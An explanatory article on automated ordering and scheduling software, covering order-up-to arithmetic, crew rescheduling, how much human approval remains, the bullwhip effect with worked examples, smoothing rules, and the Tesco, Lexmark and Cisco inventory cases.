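# Goal-directedness and cascading failure in automated planning systems

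## What automated planning systems do

An automated planning system is software that repeatedly turns data and forecasts into orders, routes or schedules by applying a rule or solving an optimization problem. Supermarkets use them to restock shelves, airlines to assign crews, and parcel firms to route vans. Amazon's supply chain software forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products and sets how much of each to stock and where. It directs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods, according to a company vice president in Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*.

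The failures of automated planning systems can look odd. Orders may keep swinging after demand has settled, or a flight schedule may keep collapsing after a storm has passed. Few people would say that this software wants anything. Whether it can still fail in ways that look purposeful, or run out of control, depends largely on how the parts of the system fit together and on how many of its decisions a person sees before they take effect.

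### A grocery order, step by step

*Flowr* (2026), a paper on supermarket supply chains, describes the manual work that ordering software takes over. Procurement staff gather stock levels, demand forecasts, minimum order quantities and each supplier's lead time (the delay between order and delivery). They use these to work out an order, which a category manager approves before it goes to the supplier. A large chain with hundreds of suppliers repeats this every day or every week.

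The software follows much the same steps. It reads current data and makes a forecast. A formula called the objective function scores possible plans, usually by cost, and constraints rule some plans out. A fixed rule or a solver (a program that searches for the best-scoring plan) then produces the order. The system sends the order and repeats the sequence hours or days later.

Suppose a warehouse supplies tinned tomatoes to a chain's stores and reorders once a day. It has 120 cases in stock and another 150 on the way from the supplier, and it owes the stores 10 cases that it could not deliver yesterday. Its inventory position is the stock on hand plus the stock on order, minus unfilled customer orders, which comes to 260 cases. The inputs to a real system can be almost this simple. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) studies language models as ordering systems. The model receives the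 stock on hand, the orders in transit, the last period's arrivals, demand and sales, and an order recommended by a conventional algorithm.

The system then uses a demand forecast, say 100 cases a day. The supplier takes two days to deliver and the next chance to order is a day away, so today's order has to cover three days of expected demand, or 300 cases. The warehouse also needs safety stock because forecasts can be wrong.

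How much safety stock is a question for the objective function. Disney and Lambrecht (2008), in *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains*, give a common one: in each period, every unit left in stock costs an amount $H$ and every unit short costs an amount $B$. A standard result says that the cheapest target is the one that covers demand with probability $B/(B+H)$. If holding a case for a day costs 1 cent and being a case short costs 19 cents, that probability is 95%. Suppose forecast errors over the three days follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 36.5 cases. Covering 95% of outcomes then takes 1.64 standard deviations, or about 60 cases. Writing $L$ for the lead time, $\hat{D}$ for forecast daily demand, $k$ for the number of standard deviations and $\hat{\sigma}$ for their size, the target level is

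$$S = (L+1)\hat{D} + k\hat{\sigma} = 3 \times 100 + 1.64 \times 36.5 \approx 360$$

and the order is the target minus the inventory position: 360 − 260 = 100 cases. This is the order-up-to rule, which orders whatever brings the inventory position back to a target level. The bookkeeping matters a good deal. A program that overlooked the 150 cases in transit would order 250.

Constraints then rule out the exact figure. If the supplier sells only full pallets of 48 cases, the warehouse can order 96 or 144 cases but not 100. Storage space, truck capacity and use-by dates narrow the choice further.

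Planning for one product takes only subtraction and some rounding, but when many products compete for the same space, the system needs a solver. Amazon's current design, which went live in 2020, covers several layers of warehouses that supply one another, with uncertain demand and lead times. The problem is so complex that its objective function can't be written in closed form, as Amazon scientist Salal Humair explains in Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system*. Humair's team used Lagrangian decomposition, which breaks the problem into many small ones and sets a price on the shared capacity each one uses. When space in a warehouse is scarce, its price rises, and the calculation for each product gives less stock there. Someone looking for a single stated goal in such a system would mostly find small problems that share a set of prices.

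After sending the order, the system waits for its next run. Many planners use a rolling horizon, which means they plan several periods ahead, carry out only the first period's plan, then plan again with new data. The tomato warehouse might project its orders for two weeks so that the supplier can prepare, but commit only to today's order.

The next run counts today's 100 cases in the inventory position, which reduces tomorrow's order. This is a feedback loop, because the system's output becomes one of its inputs. The loop is stabilizing, since a larger order today leads to a smaller one tomorrow. But the goods take two days to arrive, and the forecast may change in the meantime, which changes the target too. That delay is one source of the bullwhip effect, in which orders become more variable as they pass from the shop up to the factory.

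### Crews after a cancellation

An airline's system for reassigning crews has the same parts, but it starts from an existing timetable that has been disrupted. Suppose a crew is due to fly from Chicago to Denver and then on to Seattle, and snow cancels the Chicago departure. The data include the location of every pilot and flight attendant, the hours each has worked and the aircraft types each may fly. The forecast includes when Chicago will reopen. The constraints include legal limits on duty time and minimum rest, as well as geography, since a pilot stuck in Chicago cannot fly a plane out of Denver. The objective function penalizes cancellations, delays, overtime and hotel rooms.

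No subtraction will produce a crew plan. The textbook method lists a very large number of legal work sequences for the available crews and picks the cheapest combination that deals with every flight:

$$\min \sum_j c_j x_j + \sum_i p_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_{ij} x_j + y_i = 1 \ \text{ for every flight } i$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the plan uses work sequence $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is the cost of that sequence. The entry $a_{ij}$ is 1 if sequence $j$ includes flight $i$. Setting $y_i$ to 1 cancels flight $i$ at a penalty of $p_i$. Another constraint limits each crew to one sequence. Airlines use more elaborate formulations with a similar structure.

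The total cost of a plan includes a penalty, $p_i$, for each cancelled flight. If staffing the Seattle flight would add more to the total than the penalty for cancelling it, the solver cancels it. This can happen even when a rested crew is in the terminal, because that crew saves more money on another route. To passengers at the gate, this can look like a deliberate decision to strand them. In a way it is, but people made that decision when they chose the value of $p_i$, perhaps years earlier.

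How far a disturbance spreads depends on slack, the spare stock, time, staff or capacity that can absorb it. If the airline keeps a reserve crew in Denver, that crew flies to Seattle and the disruption ends. The tomato warehouse's 60 cases of safety stock serve the same purpose. Slack costs money even on days when nothing goes wrong, and an objective function can include that cost. In Disney and Lambrecht's version for a factory, slack is production capacity above average demand. Each idle unit of capacity costs something, and each unit produced beyond the limit costs an overtime premium. A planner who minimizes such a formula keeps only as much slack as the expected overtime justifies, so the amount depends heavily on the estimate of how often things go wrong.

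Without a reserve crew, the Seattle flight is cancelled. The next morning's departure from Seattle, which was to use the same aircraft and crew, now has neither. Each cancellation leaves more people and planes in the wrong place, which makes further cancellations more likely. A failure like this, in which each failed part makes the next more likely to fail, is called a cascade. Unlike the warehouse's feedback loop, which damps a disturbance, the feedback loop in a cascade amplifies it.

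Airlines can also replan on a rolling horizon. The system might work out assignments for the next three days, issue only those for the next few hours, and run again when new data comes in. This helps only if each new plan arrives before the situation it describes has changed.

### How much a person still approves

A solver's output can go to a scheduler's screen or straight to the crews' phones. The mathematics is the same, but the degree of automation differs. Three degrees are useful to distinguish: the system only gives advice, a person approves only the exceptions, or the system carries out the plan with no human step.

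In an advisory system, the software proposes an order and a person places it. GrubMarket, an American food distribution company, introduced such a product in November 2026. The product drafts purchase orders from suppliers' documents, and staff can review each draft before creating an order (EconoTimes, *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders*, 2026).

Under approval of exceptions, most orders go out untouched and staff review only those the system flags. The grocery chain Delhaize is moving in this direction. Its system approves about 20% of order proposals for distribution centres without user intervention, and the chain is aiming for 50%, according to Food & Beverage Outlook's *Delhaize Boosts Grocery Forecast Accuracy with SymphonyAI Replenishment Platform*. Staff change about 10% of the dry-goods orders they review and 20% of the fresh-food orders. These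 rates alone do not show whether the proposals are good or reviewers have stopped looking very hard.

PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026) reported in December that software from Atomic, a Boston startup, now automates 90% of purchasing across hundreds of DashMarts, the convenience stores run by the American delivery company DoorDash. Employees handle the exceptions that the software flags. The 90% figure is not directly comparable with Delhaize's 20%, which counts order proposals for distribution centres rather than purchasing for stores. In both arrangements, the flagging rule determines which orders people see, so an order that is wrong in a way the rule does not test for will go out unreviewed.

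Amazon removed the human step from buying some goods more than a decade ago. In 2011 its buying still relied heavily on spreadsheets. The company then ran randomized trials over several months, starting with media products, in which algorithms managed some items and staff managed others. Staff could override the algorithms but seldom did. Around 2014 managers decided to make whole categories fully automatic, despite a warning at a senior meeting that "all hell will break loose". According to Amazon Science, the company's own publication, more products were in stock afterwards and costs fell. The practice spread under an internal programme called Hands off the Wheel. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* describes forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning as partly or fully automated, and says that suppliers who want a deal now often negotiate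 with a computer portal.

### Tools that place their own orders

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage from the critique that distinguishes tools from agents by their instructions. A tool uses the data it has to calculate which action would maximize some parameter, then shows a user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation, then executes the action.

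Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. He said that practically all existing software could run this way and usually did. His larger argument was that very capable AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent.

A replenishment system scores order quantities by their cost, much as Google Maps scores routes, and nothing in the calculation rewards deceiving anyone. However, Karnofsky's tools present their reasoning in a form that users can follow, and large planning systems often do not. Humair said that when a supplier asked Amazon why its stock levels had changed, finding the answer could take hundreds of hours of staff time. Even so, a replenishment system is clearly the sort of specialized, unglamorous software that the 2012 critique described.

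But it still sends the order, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's wording. The resulting classification is strange. GrubMarket's product is a tool, although its makers call it an AI agent. DoorDash's purchasing software is an agent for most of what it buys and a tool for the exceptions it passes to staff. Amazon's trial system, whose decisions stood unless somebody overrode them, falls between the two. Karnofsky did say that programmers can usually switch software between the two modes, and *AI Agents for Inventory Control* shows how small the change can be. In one mode a person comments on a proposed order and the model revises it, while in another the model orders autonomously under general guidance from a supervisor.

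One reader pointed out below the reproduced passage that scripts for checking servers and sending email under certain conditions are already agents. Read literally, the definition therefore covers many ordinary programs, including those that have stocked warehouses for years. If executing a plan is not enough to make something an agent in the sense that mattered to Karnofsky, the definition needs a further condition.

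## How ordering rules amplify changes in demand

Many of the programs that have stocked warehouses for years use arithmetic about as simple as that of the tomato order. When several of these programs form a chain, each ordering from the next, that arithmetic is enough to turn a small change in demand at the shop into large swings at the factory. Disney and Lambrecht recount that Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was among the first to describe this pattern, in 1961, and called it demand amplification. The name "bullwhip effect" came from Procter & Gamble, where executives noticed that orders for nappies varied far more than babies' use of them.

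### One step in demand

Last week's order under the order-up-to rule left the inventory position at that week's target, $S_{t-1}$. Customers have since bought $D_t$ cases, so this week's order has to replace those cases and make up any change in the target:

$$q_t = D_t + (S_t - S_{t-1})$$

With a fixed target, the order equals demand, so the supplier gets accurate information about sales. But the target usually depends on a forecast, which the software updates at every run.

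Leave out safety stock, so that the target is just the lead time multiplied by the forecast, $S_t = L\hat{D}_t$. Here $L$ follows the convention of Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter on the mathematics of the effect: an order placed at the end of week $t$ arrives at the start of week $t+L$. This $L$ already includes the wait until the next order, so it equals the $L+1$ of the tomato formula. Suppose the forecast is the average of the last $p$ weeks' demand. Each week the newest figure enters the average and the oldest drops out. That moves the forecast by $(D_t - D_{t-p})/p$ and the target by $L$ times as much, so the order becomes

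$$q_t = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)D_t - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p}$$

In a hypothetical chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each stage uses a 5-week average and a lead time of 4 weeks, and orders reach the next stage without delay. Customers have long bought 4 cases of beer a week, but from week 1 on they buy 8. The retailer's first order is 1.8 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = 11.2 cases. The wholesaler treats those 11.2 cases as its demand, and the same formula gives an order of 17.0. The distributor orders 27.3, and the factory starts to brew 46.0, so a 4-case rise in customer demand has raised production by 42 cases.

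| Weekly order | Weeks 1–5 | Weeks 6–10 | Weeks 11–15 | Weeks 16–20 | From week 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 11.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 17.0 | 5.4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Distributor | 27.3 | −3.8 | 10.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Factory | 46.0 | −28.7 | 21.1 | 6.4 | 8 |

The retailer orders 11.2 cases a week because its target has to rise from 16 cases to 32, and an extra 3.2 cases a week for five weeks supplies the extra 16. After that, its average has caught up with demand and it orders 8. One stage up, the wholesaler's forecast does not distinguish this one-off purchase from lasting demand, so by week 5 the wholesaler is planning for sales of 11.2 a week. When the retailer's orders drop to 8, the wholesaler has too much stock and cuts its own orders to 5.4, below what customers are buying.

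The negative numbers are returns, which Chen and colleagues assume cost nothing. Without returns, the surplus has to be sold first, so the distributor orders nothing for six weeks and the factory brews nothing for fifteen, while customers keep buying exactly 8 cases a week.

### How much variability each stage adds

Real demand moves up and down every week. If each week's demand is independent of the last, the variance of the orders follows directly from the formula, because the variances of the two demand terms add up:

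$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} \;\geq\; \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

This is the bound in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000), by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. It is exact when there is no safety stock. With safety stock, the ratio can be higher because the software also keeps revising its estimate of how wrong the forecasts are. For $L = 4$ and $p = 5$, the bound is 3.88, so orders swing roughly twice as widely as demand.

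The bound here depends only on the ratio of lead time to averaging period. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of 5 lowers it to 1.48, but the forecast then takes 20 weeks to absorb a real change in sales. If a retailer's lead time doubles, it needs twice as much history to keep the same bound. The bound is also lower when demand drifts slowly. With a 5-week average and a correlation of 0.9 between one week's demand and the next, it falls to about 2.2.

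Chen and colleagues also found that a more elaborate forecast can make a retailer's orders more erratic. Exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent weeks more weight, produces a ratio of 5.8 in the same example when its forecast errors are as large as those of the 5-week average. Adding a trend to the forecast raises the ratio further, even if demand has no trend, because the software must revise another estimate every week.

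The effect compounds over several stages. If every firm forecasts from the orders it receives, the bounds multiply, and two stages give 3.88 × 3.88, or about 15. The true figure for this example is higher, about 19, because the retailer tends to place a low order five weeks after a high one, and the wholesaler's 5-week average amplifies that pattern.

The retailer can reduce this amplification by sending its sales figures to every firm up the chain, so that each can forecast from what customers buy. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the lead times of successive stages then add up, so two stages behave like one stage with a lead time of 8. The variance of orders is then 9.3 times the variance of customer demand, compared with 15 times when the figures aren't shared. A ratio of 1 would mean no amplification.

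Sharing data corrects the forecasts but leaves the lead times in place, so it does not remove the effect. When sales rise, every firm still has to raise its target, fill its own pipeline and pass on the one-off purchases of the firms below it. In the beer example, the first orders become 11.2, 14.4, 17.6 and 20.8. Each stage now adds 3.2 cases instead of multiplying the increase by 1.8. This is close to the best that sharing can do, since the model assumes that all the firms use the same forecasting method and ordering rule.

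### Careless players and rational firms

Every firm in these calculations counts its stock correctly and follows a sensible rule. For a long time, though, the best-known evidence for the bullwhip effect came from players of the Beer Distribution Game, who did neither. MIT developed the game to teach management students about delays and feedback. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, used the game as an experiment.

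The four players on a team each run one business in a beer supply chain, either the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory. Each player starts with 12 cases in stock and pays 50 cents a week for every case held and a dollar a week for every case owed to a customer. Beer arrives at least three weeks after it is ordered at the factory and at least four weeks after it is ordered elsewhere. Consumers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 from week 5 onward, but only the retailer sees these purchases, and the players may not talk to one another. Each player puts a dollar into a pot that goes to the team with the lowest costs.

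The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a benchmark that Sterman computed by simulation. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Stocks ran out, then piled up, in a cycle of about 21 weeks. These figures come from 11 of 48 games, because Sterman dropped games with serious bookkeeping errors. Players tended to do slightly worse in the dropped games, so if anything the published results overstate how well the players did.

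To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each one's orders:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(S' - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{goods on order})$$

$S'$ is the player's target, and $\alpha$ is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week. The parameter $\beta$ is the share of goods already on order that the player takes into account, so a value of 1 means the player counts all of them. The average $\beta$ was 0.34, and only 5 of the 44 players had a value above two-thirds. Sterman compared players who overlook goods on order to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

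One factory player ignored the supply line and tried to close 65% of the gap every week. When incoming orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player raised production to 50 and ended up with 69 in stock. Another player counted all the beer on order and closed only 35% of the gap each week. Although the distributor's orders reached 50 cases, this factory's own orders varied less than the orders it received.

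The benchmark's best settings were $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and a constant demand forecast, which together amount to an order-up-to rule with a fixed target. As the first formula in this section shows, such a rule passes on changes in demand without amplifying them.

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave with a high peak and a deep trough, and some refused to believe that demand had risen once and then stayed constant. They had blamed customers for swings that their own orders caused, and many thought better forecasting was the solution.

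Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, reject the idea that the players' errors are the main problem. They argue that rational firms would produce the effect anyway, and identify four causes:

- Forecast updating. Each firm treats incoming orders as news about future demand, as in the beer example.
- Order batching. A shop that sells 100 cases a week but orders once a month sends its supplier an order for 400 followed by three weeks of silence.
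- Price fluctuation. If a discount exceeds the cost of storage, a buyer should stock up now and stop ordering later. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors involved buying ahead of need.
- Rationing and shortage gaming. When a supplier can fill only half of all orders and gives every customer half of what it asked for, a customer who needs 100 cases does well to ask for 200. Once supply recovers, the extra orders vanish.

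Their companion paper, *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), models the causes mathematically. In each model, orders vary more than demand even though everyone decides rationally, according to Moll's literature review, *The Bullwhip Effect* (2013).

Firms should train or replace their buyers if Sterman's explanation is the important one. But if Lee and colleagues are right, even a perfect buyer in the same position would send out erratic orders, so firms need shorter lead times, steadier prices and different contracts.

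The two explanations are compatible. Sterman's game has no discounts, no charge for placing an order and no rival customers competing for scarce beer, so only forecast updating, of the four causes, could operate in it. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran a version that removed the usual operational causes and told everyone the distribution of demand, but the bullwhip effect persisted. Rational ordering and human error can therefore each produce the effect, though neither experiment shows how much each contributes in real firms. Sterman found it implausible that managers forget their own orders, and suspected that the neglect arises across a whole market, where each firm knows what it has on order but not what its competitors have.

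### What automation removes and what it builds in

Software should avoid the costly mistake that Sterman's players made, because an order-up-to program subtracts everything already on order every time, provided the records are right. Software also reduces the cost of placing an order, and that cost is one reason buyers batch their orders. Lee and colleagues report that electronic purchasing cut General Electric's cost of processing an order from $50 to $5, and they recommend computer-assisted ordering as a remedy. But cheaper ordering does not help much if the supplier still charges far less per unit for a full truck.

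Software that updates its forecast and recalculates the target at every run responds to every week's demand, for every product, unless someone has programmed it not to. This includes odd weeks that a human buyer might decide to ignore.

Automation can also synchronize buyers. Many manufacturers order parts through material requirements planning (MRP), software that works out from a production schedule which parts they need and when. When Lee and colleagues wrote their paper, firms often ran it once a month. If most of a supplier's customers run it on the first of the month, their orders arrive together, and the supplier faces a surge that no customer intended. Lee and colleagues call this "MRP jitters". Daily runs would spread the orders out, so the surge comes from how firms schedule their runs.

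How a solver responds to price fluctuations depends on its objective function. If the function includes purchase prices and storage costs, the solver will buy ahead whenever the discount is large enough, and more consistently than a busy human buyer would.

A plain order-up-to rule can have an effect similar to shortage gaming when deliveries slow down, even if no buyer is bluffing. Suppose a shortage stretches the lead time from 4 weeks to 6 and the software updates $L$ to match. At sales of 8 cases a week, the target rises from 32 to 48, and the program orders 16 extra cases from a supplier who is already short. Sterman's paper describes this adjustment as a sensible way to keep goods flowing. That is true for one buyer, but the shortage gets worse when all the buyers do it.

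Automation thus removes much of the human error but keeps most of the structure that Lee and colleagues described. The most thorough fix within that structure is to have one party plan for two, as in vendor-managed inventory, where the supplier sees the shop's sales and stock and decides what to send. This removes one round of forecasting from the chain. Lee and colleagues estimate that it reduces inventory by up to 25%.

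### Correcting only part of the gap

Chen and colleagues' bound assumes a particular pattern of demand. In *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*, Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003) obtained a more general result by analyzing the ordering rule as an engineer would analyze an amplifier.

Any record of demand is a sum of waves, some slow (a seasonal rise and fall) and some fast (a good day followed by a bad one). When demand is a single wave, an order-up-to rule produces orders that form a wave of the same length but a different height. The height of the order wave divided by the height of the demand wave measures how much the rule amplifies waves of that length. Dejonckheere and colleagues calculated this ratio for a rule using exponential smoothing and a target of five periods' demand, and found that it was above 1 at every wavelength. Very slow waves passed almost unchanged,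 while the fastest, in which demand alternates between high and low, became 59% taller. A rule that enlarges every wave also enlarges every sum of waves, so the result holds for any pattern of demand.

The team then ran the rule on 30 real demand records from a maker of consumer goods. In every case, the variance of orders was between 2.0 and 2.5 times the variance of demand. For purely random demand, the method gives a ratio of 2.44, the same as Chen and colleagues' formula gives.

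The paper's conclusion that order-up-to rules cause a bullwhip effect with any forecasting method is too strong. The three methods it works through all raise the forecast when recent demand goes up. Suppose instead that a high week tends to precede a low one, and that the forecast for next week deviates from average demand by half as much as this week's demand did, in the opposite direction. With $L = 1$, the target then falls when demand rises, and orders have a quarter of the variance of demand. Few products sell like that, and the conclusion holds for software that extrapolates from recent sales, as the common methods do.

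The remedy is a small change to the rule. An order-up-to order equals the forecast plus the whole gap between the target and the inventory position. The smoothing rule of Dejonckheere and colleagues adds only a fraction of the gap:

$$q_t = \hat{D}_t + \frac{1}{T_n}(\text{target stock} - \text{stock}) + \frac{1}{T_w}(\text{target on order} - \text{on order})$$

Stock means stock on hand minus unfilled orders. Setting $T_n = T_w = 1$ gives the order-up-to rule again. If both are 4, and a warehouse expects to sell 100 cases a day but is 40 cases below its target, it orders 110 cases instead of 140. If sales match the forecast, the gap shrinks to 30 cases the next day and to about 13 after four days.

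For random demand, the variance of orders fell to 0.42 times that of demand, so the warehouse now absorbs variation. The rule also smoothed orders in 28 of the 30 real records. It damps fast waves, which are mostly noise, but lets slow changes through and slightly amplifies some of them. This amplification explains the worst of the 30 results, where the variance of orders was still 1.5 times that of demand. The second beer-game factory had arrived at much the same policy without using control theory.

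But with smoothing, stock takes considerably longer to recover after a lasting rise in demand, and the warehouse is more likely to run out in the meantime. The retailer bears that risk while the factory gets the steadier orders, so smoothing offers little benefit under the retailer's software's objective function unless someone adds a term that rewards it. Disney and Lambrecht suggest that a retailer might gain indirectly, through lower prices or faster deliveries from a supplier that no longer has to alternate between overtime and idleness.

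In *Order volatility and supply chain costs*, Chen and Samroengraja modelled a factory with limited capacity that supplies several shops. They showed that a policy with less volatile orders does not necessarily cost less overall. The order-up-to rule takes account only of the costs of holding stock and running short, and ignores the cost of erratic orders. If a factory can change its output cheaply, the rule may therefore be the better choice, even though its orders swing more.

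### When a small change rearranges the whole plan

In the cases so far, slightly higher demand has led to a somewhat larger order. Software that plans several weeks ahead on a rolling horizon can react far more abruptly, because it also chooses when to order. A small change in the forecast can then rearrange the entire plan, which planners call planning nervousness.

Suppose a warehouse starts with empty shelves and expects to sell 20 cases in each of the next four weeks. Each delivery costs $81 regardless of size, and keeping a case from one week to the next costs $1. If the software orders all 80 cases now, the warehouse pays for one delivery and stores 60 cases after the first week, 40 after the second and 20 after the third, for a total of $81 + $120 = $201. Ordering 40 cases now and 40 in week 3 costs $162 + $40 = $202, and other schedules cost more. The software therefore picks the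 single delivery, and the supplier prepares 80 cases.

Before the order goes out, the forecast for week 4 rises from 20 cases to 21. Under the single-delivery plan, the extra case would sit in the warehouse for three weeks, and the total cost would be $204. With two deliveries, it would wait only one week, and the total would be $203. The solver switches to two deliveries to save $1, so the higher forecast cuts the current order from 80 cases to 40, with another 41 to follow in week 3.

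The supplier has 40 cases it did not expect to keep and a new order to prepare for. If it also uses planning software, the software replans its production and ingredient orders, and those plans can jump in the same way. The smoothing rule would not help here because it only damps the response to a gap in stock. This plan jumped because two very different schedules cost almost the same.

Planners can stabilize such a system by freezing the first weeks of the plan, or by adding a charge for every case by which today's order differs from the one the supplier is preparing. At 10 cents a case, the single-delivery plan, which raises the order from 80 to 81, costs $204.10, and the two-delivery plan, which cuts it to 40, costs $207. The software keeps the single delivery, so the supplier has to add one case instead of removing 40. The software would still respond to important changes in the forecast.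 If the forecast for week 4 doubled to 40 cases, it would cut today's order to 60 and take another 40 in week 4, for $224 including the charge. If today's order were frozen at 80 instead, the warehouse would need a second delivery of 20 cases and pay $282.

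## Documented failures of automated ordering

Companies rarely publish the orders their software places, so there are few public accounts of automated ordering, and these tend to describe disasters. The most informative case comes from ordinary trading at Tesco, the largest grocer in the United Kingdom, which introduced software to order goods for its stores in the late 1990s and early 2000s. *Removing bullwhip from the Tesco supply chain* (Potter and Disney, 2010) reports that this software raised the day-to-day variability of work at regional depots by 185%. The depots needed extra resources to handle the peaks, and the swings spread to suppliers, causing sudden, unexpected demand for trucks.

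### Two companies that changed the rule

Tesco's software reviewed stock twice a day. It forecast sales by blending averages over one, three and seven days, with weights that depended on the product. Milk sells steadily, so its forecast relied mostly on the seven-day average. Ice lolly sales follow the weather, so their forecast gave more weight to the latest day. Relying on shorter averages makes orders vary more. By Chen and Drezner's formula, with a target of three days' demand, the variance of orders is at least 2.2 times the variance of demand if the forecast uses a seven-day average, and at least 25 times if it uses a one-day average.

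Tesco used an order-up-to rule for popular goods that keep well, which made up 65% of its sales by value. For these goods, Potter and Disney found excessive amplification that they could reduce.

Tesco's category managers reviewed the forecasts and their weights every day, and store managers could warn of local events, such as a match at the national stadium in Cardiff. But these checks covered the forecasts for individual products, while the problem was in how the rule turned forecasts into orders. The depots could therefore face an erratic workload even when managers had approved every forecast. Tesco saw the problem more clearly after 2001, when it started to arrange its own transport from suppliers' factories and could see the peaks arriving.

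Potter and Disney spent 20 hours interviewing the system's developers, then simulated the ordering of one product in one store, hour by hour, for 165 days. When they tried the smoothing rule, which corrects only part of the gap in stock, orders became about 75% as variable as sales. Stores had to hold slightly more stock because more goods arrived early in the week, ahead of the weekend peak. Tesco adopted the change, which saved an estimated £28 million a year in distribution and warehousing.

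The remedy changed the ordering rule but not the suppliers, customers or delivery times. If delays or incentives alone had caused the swings, the remedy should have had little effect. The evidence is limited because Potter and Disney designed the remedy they evaluated and did not compare the stores with others that kept the old rule. Tesco also knew of a bullwhip effect in its operations before it installed the software, so automation made an existing problem worse.

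The American printer company Lexmark had a more extreme version of the problem at its toner factory. Its planning system set safety stock at a multiple of the current forecast, so whenever the forecast rose, the system ordered more to meet the expected demand and more again to increase the safety stock. *Removing bullwhip from Lexmark's toner operations*, by Disney, Hoshiko and colleagues, reports that the variance of production orders was 5.4 times that of demand, and the variance of stock was 27.3 times.

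In 2011 Lexmark's toner factory started using a spreadsheet that applied the smoothing rule once a week. The ratio for orders eventually fell to 0.94 and the ratio for stock to 2.15. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rule, because Lexmark had also changed its forecasting method and its cartridge plants had begun to level their own production, which sent steadier demand to the toner factory.

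Lexmark's records show that variability entered after the software had made its recommendation. For one toner that Disney and colleagues tracked, the recommended orders varied less than demand. The production planner's changes added some variation, and the factory's actual output varied more than the agreed plan. Some of the planner's changes were sensible, such as those made when a wildfire blocked a delivery route. The factory's departures from the plan were harder to justify, and their causes included equipment trouble and overreaction to messages from downstream. Lexmark still had the planner enter the week's data by hand, because a person would notice if a truck had left with two kinds of toner and the records showed only one arriving.

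### Cisco's duplicate orders

The network equipment maker Cisco Systems suffered a far larger and better-known loss. In April 2001 Cisco (2001) told investors to expect quarterly revenue about 30% below the previous quarter's $6.7 billion. It also announced 8,500 job cuts and a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory. According to Cisco's annual report, the final charge was $2.25 billion, compared with the $339 million it had set aside for inventory in all of the previous year.

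By the end of July, Cisco had used $572 million of the reserve. Of this, $329 million went to settling commitments to buy parts, and $105 million covered inventory that it scrapped. When components were scarce, Cisco had stockpiled those with long lead times and committed itself to buying more.

Customers were also responding to the shortage. Suppose a firm needs 100 routers and its usual distributor has none. It orders 100 from that distributor and 100 from another, planning to cancel the slower order. Until it cancels, the manufacturer's backlog includes 200 routers for a customer that needs 100. This resembles the shortage gaming that Lee and colleagues described, except that the customer duplicates an order instead of inflating it.

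Erica Plambeck of Stanford University argued that Cisco would have lost much less if it had not counted duplicate orders as real demand, MHL News reported. With Mor Armony of New York University, Plambeck modelled a manufacturer that sells through two distributors and does not recognize duplicate orders. The manufacturer overestimates demand. It also mistakes each cancelled duplicate for a customer who got tired of waiting, so it overestimates how many sales it loses through delay. Both errors make extra capacity look worthwhile, and in one example the manufacturer builds 20% too much.

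Plambeck called the model "not very realistic", and under some conditions it leads the manufacturer to build too little. The model shows how duplicate orders could have misled Cisco, but it doesn't include a count of the duplicates Cisco actually received.

Cisco's annual report states that purchases followed demand forecasts, but not to what extent software produced those forecasts or placed the orders. Chief executive John Chambers had assured investors that Cisco's systems could forecast demand with near-scientific precision, according to Dataquest's *Cisco's Comeback*. The most specific accusation against the software came from an executive at Dell, a rival, who told The Register (2001) that Cisco's sales staff and partners sometimes booked an order three times without the system detecting it. The Register described this as "strictly hearsay".

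The managers' actions are better documented. In November 2000 Cisco raised its sales forecasts and predicted revenue growth of 50% to 60% for the fiscal year, according to InternetNews' *Investors Must Believe Their Own Eyes*. Chambers kept to the 50% forecast until 6 February. The chief financial officer, Larry Carter, said inventory was growing because Cisco was trying to keep up with customers. Critics quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2001) suspected that pressure to justify the share price had blinded the company.

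Shortages had produced similar bubbles in other businesses. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) lists memory chips in the 1980s and Hewlett-Packard's laser printers among the products whose makers faced inflated orders. Scarce parts, worried customers and ambitious managers can therefore explain Cisco's surplus without automation playing any special role. The evidence shows at most that Cisco's celebrated information systems did not prevent the surplus.

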